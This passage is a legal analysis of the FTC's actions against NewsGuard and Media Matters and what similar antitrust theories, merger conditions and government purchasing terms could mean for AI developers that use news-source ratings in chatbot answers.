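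The Media Matters case is the closest parallel. In November 2023 the group reported that X was placing large companies' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. The FTC sent it a broad demand on the same day as its demand to NewsGuard. In August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand to Media Matters as probable retaliation. A divided appeals court refused to suspend her order while the FTC appealed, according to Mealey's *D.C. Circuit Won't Stay Injunction In Dispute With FTC* (2025). Dreid (2026) reports in *DC Circ. Digs Into FTC Rationale For Media Matters Probe* that the judges questioned the FTC's lawyer harshly in April 2026.

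NewsGuard's position differs from Media Matters' in two ways. Media Matters could point to one article that had angered powerful people, while NewsGuard publishes ratings all the time and can't name a particular rating that prompted the demand. The FTC had also withdrawn its demand to NewsGuard before Friedrich ruled. A win for Media Matters would help NewsGuard show that such demands can be retaliation, but it wouldn't settle whether the FTC can put conditions on a merger.

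### Whether AI developers could share a rating

The advertising orders don't cover AI search, so any implications for it are inferences. A developer that licensed NewsGuard's scores on its own should face little risk under the FTC's theory, because its agreement would be with a supplier, not a competitor. If five developers separately chose the same scores because they thought them the best available, that should normally be lawful too.

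The risk would rise if the five agreed to exclude every outlet that scored below 60. Suppose the weekly paper that covers Dana Whitlock scored 55. If one developer excluded it, the town's residents could still find its reporting through another chatbot. If all five excluded it under the agreement, the paper would disappear from AI search, and no developer could gain users by bringing it back. The paper could make much the same complaint as the publishers in the FTC's case.

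Competitors can still cooperate on standards, within limits. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring had packed a meeting with supporters to keep plastic pipe out of a safety code. The Supreme Court refused to exempt them from competition law but recognised that shared standards can have benefits if the process is fair and considers a product's merits. By analogy, developers could probably agree on a common format for facts about who owns an outlet, or fund a rater that hears appeals. They would run less legal risk if each set its own cut-off and didn't discuss particular newspapers with the others.

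Developers would also have a free-speech defence, since *Moody* suggests that the First Amendment protects at least some of their choices about what to show. The defence would be strongest for a company that made its choice independently. Newspapers have a right to choose their articles too, but that right doesn't allow them to fix prices together.

### Whether a merger or purchasing condition could forbid a rating

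If two AI companies wanted to merge, the FTC could ask them for a promise like Omnicom's. The companies might accept it to get their deal approved, even if they expected to win in court. The rater would lose the customer without taking part in the negotiations. NewsGuard has questioned whether the First Amendment allows this, and Friedrich didn't decide that question when ruling on harm.

A condition copied from the Dentsu settlement would presumably treat the user as the client. A chatbot could then apply accuracy ratings only when a user asked for them. NewsGuard's browser extension would be acceptable, because subscribers choose to install it. A developer that used ratings to keep lookalike sites out of everyone's answers might break the condition, unless the sites counted as fraudulent.

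Such a condition would also fit badly with the FTC's draft policy on AI, which says that customers expect a chatbot to aim for accuracy. The advertising orders treat a judgement that a news report is false as a political viewpoint. A developer that marked down an outlet for publishing falsehoods could therefore be following the draft policy while violating the condition.

As a buyer, a government agency could probably require that its own chatbot not use a particular rating. It would have a much weaker case for telling the vendor to drop the rating from products sold to other customers. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a condition on grants to fight AIDS that required groups to adopt the government's view as their own. The ruling suggests that the government can't use its funding to control what a company says elsewhere.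 Even a condition limited to the agency's own chatbot could be unlawful if an official imposed it to punish the rater.

### A single point of pressure

The dispute also shows the danger of relying on one rater. Officials who wanted to change which sources ten separate AI systems trust would have to pressure ten companies. If all ten used NewsGuard, officials could pressure it alone, by making its work expensive or frightening its customers.

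There is some evidence that customers become frightened. NewsGuard says that a long-standing client, which it doesn't name, said it wouldn't renew its contract because "recent developments" required "a more cautious approach". Apparently no one had ordered the client to leave. Carr had already sent his 2024 letter to four technology companies, at least three of which build AI products. None of this shows that the letter changed an AI system, and AI companies apparently weren't using NewsGuard's domestic ratings.

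A developer could protect itself by using several raters, storing the evidence behind their scores and being ready to replace any of them quickly. It could then keep working if a government ruined one rater, or if a rater softened its scores to avoid trouble. These steps wouldn't help against a condition written like the advertising orders, which would restrict NewsGuard's scores and perhaps Wikipedia's source list too. The developer would then have to defend its own right to judge sources, and it might give up that right to get a merger approved, as Omnicom did.
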